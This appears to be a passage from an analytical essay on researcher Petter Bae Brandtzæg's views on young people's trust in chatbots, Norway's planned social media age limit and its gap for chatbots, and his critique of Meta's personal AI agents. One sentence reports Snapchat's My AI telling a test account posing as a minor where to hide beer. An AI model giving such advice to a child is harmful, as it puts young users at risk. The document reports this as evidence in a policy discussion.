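In the November 2025 interview, Brandtzæg's remedy for misplaced trust is regulation. He does not ask for AI literacy, although it is another obvious remedy. AI literacy means knowing how AI systems work, what they get wrong and whose interests they serve. The two papers on mental health advice don't propose lessons for users either. They recommend hybrid services, in which AI helps with clarity and speed while professionals remain responsible for the advice.

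If he is right that critical users follow the advice anyway, it makes sense not to rely much on teaching people to be critical. *He Just Does Everything Right. He's Simply Smart*, from the German institute Leibniz-HBI, gives some support to this. It found that young people were keenly aware that AI imitates human communication, yet still treated it as a partner that listens and helps with small and large decisions. Roxy, 13, pointed out that it doesn't even have a face, and Nayla, 16, valued that it never judges her. Neither seems confused about what she is talking to, so they would learn little from a lesson explaining that chatbots aren't people.

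In the experiment with named authors, the answers were the same in both conditions, but adding the names cut ChatGPT's share from 39% to 24%. Participants who saw ChatGPT's name complained more often that its answers were too general (19%, up from 7%) and too factual and cold (16%, up from 8%). They were more suspicious but had no better grounds for judging the advice. Brandtzaeg and Skjuve see some value in this aversion as a guard against overreliance, but expect it may fade as young people get used to AI.

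Useful literacy would have to make people better at telling good answers from bad ones, which none of these studies measured. For mental health, that probably means teaching that a long answer isn't a sign of care, that a chatbot can't diagnose anyone from a paragraph, and that some problems need a person who can ask questions back. Bråten's argument also implies that knowledge about AI isn't enough, because people need a rival model to weaken a model monopoly. For a teenager with a question about anxiety, that means knowing something about anxiety or having someone else to ask.

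## His case for regulation: Norway's social media age limit and Meta's personal agents

Brandtzæg has said since late 2025 that AI needs regulation. Two cases give some idea of what he has in mind. One is Norway's planned age limit for social media, apparently the subject of one of his Norwegian op-eds. The other is Meta's plan to give everyone a personal AI agent, which he criticised in his August 2026 essay.

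### How the age limit changed

The plan began as a ban on offering social media to children under 15, which the Norwegian Government announced in *Norway Moves Forward with Age Limit for Social Media* (2025). The ministries sent it out for consultation that July. Johnson (2026) explains in *Mindreårige på sosiale medier* ("Minors on social media") that platforms would have had to take "necessary measures" to keep out users they knew with reasonable certainty to be too young. They would have been barred from collecting more personal data than they needed to check someone's age, and could have been fined for breaking the rules.

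After the consultation, the government moved the limit to 1 January of the year a child turns 16. According to the Norwegian Government's *Norwegian Social Media age restrictions Law on Track to Be Introduced* (2026), this gives a whole school cohort access at the same time. A child born in early January would get access just before turning 16, and one born in late December just after turning 15.

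European law forced a bigger change. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, an online company is generally subject only to the rules of the EEA country where it is based, so Norway can't simply impose duties on a platform based in Ireland. The Norwegian Government's *Draft Act on age limit for social media use*, submitted for European review in May 2026, therefore no longer imposes any duties on companies. It only states that children should not have access to social media until the year they turn 16.

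The duty to check ages would come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to Xinhua's *Norway moves forward with social media age limit for children* (2026), the government reported in August that the European Commission and the EEA's supervisory authority had responded positively. Norway may set a national limit if its law adds no obligations for the companies.

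However, the DSA is not yet part of Norwegian law, and adopting it would give the Commission enforcement powers in Norway. The Centre Party objects to this transfer of power, according to Digi.no's *Håndheving av aldersgrense i sosiale medier gir regjeringen hodepine* (2026) ("Enforcing a social media age limit gives the government a headache"). The government says it expects companies to comply from day one anyway, but it can only ask them to until the DSA is in place.

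On 19 October 2026, the government announced that it would aim the limit at harmful platforms, including some games and messaging services. Digi.no's *Regjeringen* (2026) reports that the government expects the law to cover TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox as they are now designed, and possibly YouTube. Lene Vågslid, the minister for children and families, would not say which platforms would remain open to younger children.

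The law was still only a plan at the start of December 2026. In October, Dagen's *Lovforslag om aldersgrense for sosiale medier kommer i desember* (2026) ("Bill on social media age limit coming in December") reported that the government intended to put the bill before the Storting, Norway's parliament, in December. The government wants it in force during 2027. The EU may also set an age limit, though a less strict one than Norway's. In September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for banning children under 13 from social media and not allowing those under 15 to have their own accounts, according to Digi.no's *EU vil ha 13-års aldersgrense på sosiale medier* (2026) ("EU wants an age limit of 13 on social media").

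### Whether it covers chatbots

To count as social media under the May 2026 draft, a service must let users create a profile and connect with other users. It must also store what users upload and spread it to the public without editorial control. On this wording, ChatGPT and Replika seem to meet neither condition, because a teenager who confides in them is talking to a company's system rather than another user, and the conversation is private. An app where users publish chatbots for others to talk to would come closer to meeting them.

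The draft's optional wording about harmful social media is most naturally read as a third condition, so a service would have to be social media as well as harmful to be covered. A highly addictive companion app could therefore still fall outside the law. The government has since had to rethink its exemptions for games and messaging, so the final bill may define its scope differently.

The draft's reasoning also leaves chatbots out. The Norwegian Government's *EEA-hearing*, the consultation paper that accompanied the draft, describes content risk as harmful material "uploaded by other users" and contact risk as children meeting people who wish them ill. No other user was involved when My AI told a test account where to hide beer. Tech Policy Press' *AI Is Not Social Media* argues more generally that child safety policy has for three decades dealt with people who target others through a platform.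 *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, argues that lawmakers elsewhere also did not write new or existing age-check laws with AI chatbots in mind.

My AI is a partial exception because it is part of Snapchat. If the law covers Snapchat, a 13-year-old loses the chatbot along with the rest of the app, but can still open ChatGPT in a browser.

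The title of Brandtzæg's op-ed "Aldersgrensen som glemte chatboten" ("The age limit that forgot the chatbot") seems to refer to this gap. Only the title is available, so it isn't clear whether he asks for the same age limit on chatbots, a separate law for AI companions, or design rules that protect users of every age, which would have very different effects. SINTEF's list of his work appears to run from newest to oldest, which would put the op-ed before the end of March 2026, when the government had not yet decided to target harmful platforms.

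Extending the age limit would be the simplest option. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues against reusing age verification and bans from social media policy, because they cut children off from a technology's benefits without targeting its risks. The objection is somewhat persuasive for general chatbots, because pupils also use them for schoolwork.

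The Tech Policy Press article favors a separate category for companion and role-play apps. It argues that a child confiding in a chatbot designed to feel like a best friend is in a very different situation from one who wants an essay proofread. In its authors' data, 60% of teenage users turn to conversational AI for friendship and 49% for emotional support.

Andrew McStay, a British researcher on emotional AI, has criticised the UK's plan because rules aimed at romantic bots miss the general chatbots that teenagers confide in. Brandtzæg's research supports this criticism. The student in his questionnaire study who opened up about difficult things did so to ChatGPT, a general chatbot, so a law that classified products by what they are sold for would not cover that conversation. Classifying them by how people use them is hard to write into law, since someone can ask for help with algebra and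 talk about a break-up in the same chat.

### What the replies to the consultation asked for

Three public bodies that replied to the 2025 proposal accepted an age limit in principle, but none thought it was enough.

The Norwegian Media Authority, Medietilsynet (2025), thought an age limit of 15 could reduce risk. It mainly objected to combining a broad definition with a list of exemptions, which could catch many fairly harmless services while letting dangerous ones through. Its main example was Snapchat, which could probably pass as a messaging service after a few simple changes, even though it allows groups of up to 200 people and rewards daily contact with "streaks". The authority wanted the limit to depend on whether a service has risky functions, and the government's October change brought the proposal much closer to this.

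That principle could cover chatbots too if the law applied it to all services, not only social media. The authority also warned that lawmakers might later regret exemptions they make now, because features change faster than legislation. It was referring to games and messaging apps, but the warning applies at least as well to chatbots.

The Norwegian Consumer Council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), was more critical. It said the proposal took services away from children when it should have held companies responsible for making those services suitable. It would rather ban surveillance-based advertising, remove addictive features and enforce existing privacy and marketing law, which would protect people without having to check anyone's age. It opposed a national age verification requirement, noting that downloads of VPNs, which can hide a user's location, surged after the UK introduced such a requirement.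 Children without money of their own might choose free VPNs, some of which monitor their users' activity.

The council did support age limits as a supplement, graded by risk. A single function could have a higher limit than the rest of the service. Snapchat, for example, might offer ordinary messages to 13-year-olds but keep My AI for older teenagers. The council does not give this example, but its reply mentions a researcher's ethical concerns about Snapchat's AI service. For a chatbot inside a larger app, a separate limit seems better than banning or allowing the whole app. It would help less with ChatGPT, where the same function provides both comfort and homework help.

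The Ombudsperson for Children (Barneombudet) supported a limit on health grounds, but pointed out in its *Svar på høring om forslag til lov om aldersgrenser* ("Reply to the consultation on a proposed age-limit law") that a limit removes neither harmful content nor harmful features, and does nothing for those between 15 and 18. This complicates using Brandtzæg's research to justify an age limit on chatbots, because the participants in his group's two experiments on mental health advice were between 16 and 21 and would all have had access anyway.

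Sebastian Watzl, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, calls age limits "a dead end". According to the university's article *Age limits on social media are a dead end*, he wants the authorities to regulate algorithms and data collection instead. The article begins with an imaginary library that offers visitors pornographic magazines as they enter and has a shelf of terrorist manuals. Society would never accept this, but it would change what the library offers rather than keep children out. Watzl also thinks children can't be removed from social media unless someone creates safe new places for them to meet.

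This second point makes the omission of chatbots more serious. A 14-year-old who loses the app where her friends are, and has nowhere else to meet them, might well spend more time with a chatbot. The early evidence from Australia, which has had a limit of 16 since December 2025, is not much help, because many children seem to have stayed on the restricted platforms and so have no need for a substitute. Johnson reports that the Australian regulator found in March 2026 that children had not moved on a large scale to platforms the law doesn't cover. But about seven in ten parents said their children still had accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok, even though platforms had blocked or restricted some five million accounts.

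Those figures are bad news for the age limit, but they come from its first few months, when some platforms were letting users repeat the age check until they passed, so "dead end" seems premature. Watzl's case for regulating platforms instead of setting an age limit is also harder to defend than the three public bodies' case for doing both, since a country can keep 12-year-olds off TikTok and regulate the app's algorithm too. His best argument is probably political: a government that has passed an age limit may think it has dealt with the problem.

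### Zuckerberg's offer

Brandtzæg's August 2026 essay is about AI for people of all ages. It responds to *The Future Is for Everyone*, in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described his vision for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. As Brandtzæg summarises it, Zuckerberg wants everyone to have this technology so that it doesn't end up with a few powerful institutions. Each person would have an agent that understands their goals, protects their interests and helps them become healthier, wealthier and more creative.

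Zuckerberg makes a pluralist argument that people disagree about what a good life is, so each person should be free to direct the technology towards the life they choose. He opposes a single, centralised superintelligence and would allocate computing power through auctions at the lowest available price. He also refers to democratic values and institutions. His position is serious because anyone who rejects it has to explain who else should decide what AI is for, and why people should trust that decision over their own judgment.

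### Why individual gains may not add up

Brandtzæg's first objection is that a society can be worse off even if everyone in it has a better assistant. He expects people to become better at competing, persuading and protecting themselves, but to depend less on each other. He adds that climate change, pandemics and war require collective decisions, which private assistants cannot supply, however many people have one.

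Suppose, as a simple example of the problem, that a hundred people apply for one job and each has an agent to improve the application. There is still only one job, so as a group they gain very little, but none of them would want to be the only applicant without an agent. The same could happen in lawsuits, school admissions and house purchases.

But many individual gains do add up. If an agent notices that someone's medicines interact badly, that person is better off and nobody else is worse off. Agents could also help people act together, for instance by helping a tenants' association put its case to a landlord. Brandtzæg is right that collective benefits don't follow automatically from individual ones, but he hasn't yet shown that personal agents would make collective action harder, for which he needs his next argument.

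### AI capital

Brandtzæg and his colleagues use "AI capital" for resources that privately owned systems supply on demand. They contrast it with social capital, such as having a neighbour who looks after the children or a former colleague who hears about a job. He accepts that AI capital can be faster and more convenient but doubts that it is an adequate substitute for social capital.

One reason for doubt is that the two change differently over time. After one neighbour helps another, both usually find it easier to ask for help next time, so the resource grows with use. An agent may learn a lot about its user, but the user has access to AI capital without owning it, and the company can raise the price, change how the agent behaves or shut it down.

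Brandtzæg also disputes that personalisation produces diversity. He argues that diversity requires meeting people "who resist us, disagree with us and make claims on our attention", and that an agent that serves its user's goals makes no such claims. This is a good reply to Zuckerberg's pluralism, because people can each pursue their own idea of a good life without ever having to take anyone else's seriously.

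The argument still depends on AI displacing social capital, and his evidence for that is the same correlations between chatbot use and loneliness that he cites when he warns about dependence. People may instead add AI capital to the social capital they already have. Someone whose agent handles the paperwork, for example, might have more time for the neighbours. Brandtzæg's wording allows for this, since he says that Zuckerberg's vision "risks replacing some forms" of social capital.

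### Who owns the infrastructure

Brandtzæg also makes an argument about power, separate from how personal agents affect users' feelings and relationships. These agents need data centres, energy, computing power and huge amounts of human-produced data. The companies that control these resources decide which models exist, how they behave, what they cost and how far users can personalise them. Brandtzæg concludes that personalisation can create "an illusion of decentralization", because each user seems to be in charge while the companies keep the power. He also objects to auctioning computing power because it goes to those who can pay rather than those who need it.

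This is the strongest part of the essay. Zuckerberg's promise is about who gets to use superintelligence, while Brandtzæg asks who controls it. A billion people could each have an agent and still have no say in how it works. Competition would give users some power, since they could leave if they were dissatisfied. But an agent becomes more useful as it learns about its owner's health, finances and relationships, which makes leaving harder.

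### The New Mexico case

Brandtzæg supports his call for oversight with a child-safety case against Meta. According to the essay, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $567 million for a fund to address harms from its products, days before Zuckerberg published his vision. This was in addition to a $375 million penalty, which followed a jury's finding that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platform and enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. Brandtzæg takes the case as evidence that access to private technology can't replace public oversight.

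The case concerned Meta's existing products, so it is not evidence that personal agents make people lonely or weaken communities. But it is a reason for people not to rely on Meta's assurances about safety, especially for a product that would hold far more information about them than a social media account does.

Someone sceptical of new AI rules could also cite the Meta case in favour of enforcing existing laws instead, since a jury and a judge held the company to account under them. Brandtzæg's best answer would be that the money came after the harm, and that a fund for treatment and prevention can't undo what happened to the children.

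### What rules he wants

The essay proposes very few rules. It asks which kinds of AI should be public goods, which decisions should remain open to democratic deliberation, and how AI could strengthen schools, public health systems and local communities. It calls for AI that serves public purposes and for "institutions capable of holding its creators accountable". It doesn't name a regulator or propose a licence, a liability rule or an age limit.

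The opinion piece doesn't make clear what would satisfy him. A piece this short doesn't have to include a draft law, but most people can agree with accountability until they have to choose a form of it. His arguments suggest some specific measures that he doesn't mention. If the problem is that companies control AI capital, the law could give users the right to take an agent's memory to a competitor. If it is that auctions favour the rich, governments could buy computing power for schools and clinics.

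An age limit on chatbots, if that is what he asks for in his op-ed, would do little about the problems described in the essay. It might protect children while they learn to get on with other people, which fits his warnings about dependence. But at 15 or 16 they would get the same agent from the same company, and the company would have as much power as before.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

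Another of his op-eds is titled "Hvem skal vi frykte – KI eller dommedagsprofetene?" ("Whom should we fear: AI or the prophets of doom?"). Again, only the title is available, and it doesn't show how he answers the question or how he weighs present harms against the risk of catastrophe.

In the August essay, Brandtzæg agrees with Zuckerberg that a single, centralised superintelligence "would create extraordinary possibilities for authoritarian control", which suggests he doesn't dismiss large-scale dangers. Most of the essay is about slower changes, such as loneliness, weaker ties and the growing power of a few companies, and he never mentions AI escaping human control or causing human extinction. But he was replying to an essay about personal assistants and had little reason to bring up extinction, so its absence is weak evidence of how seriously he takes it.
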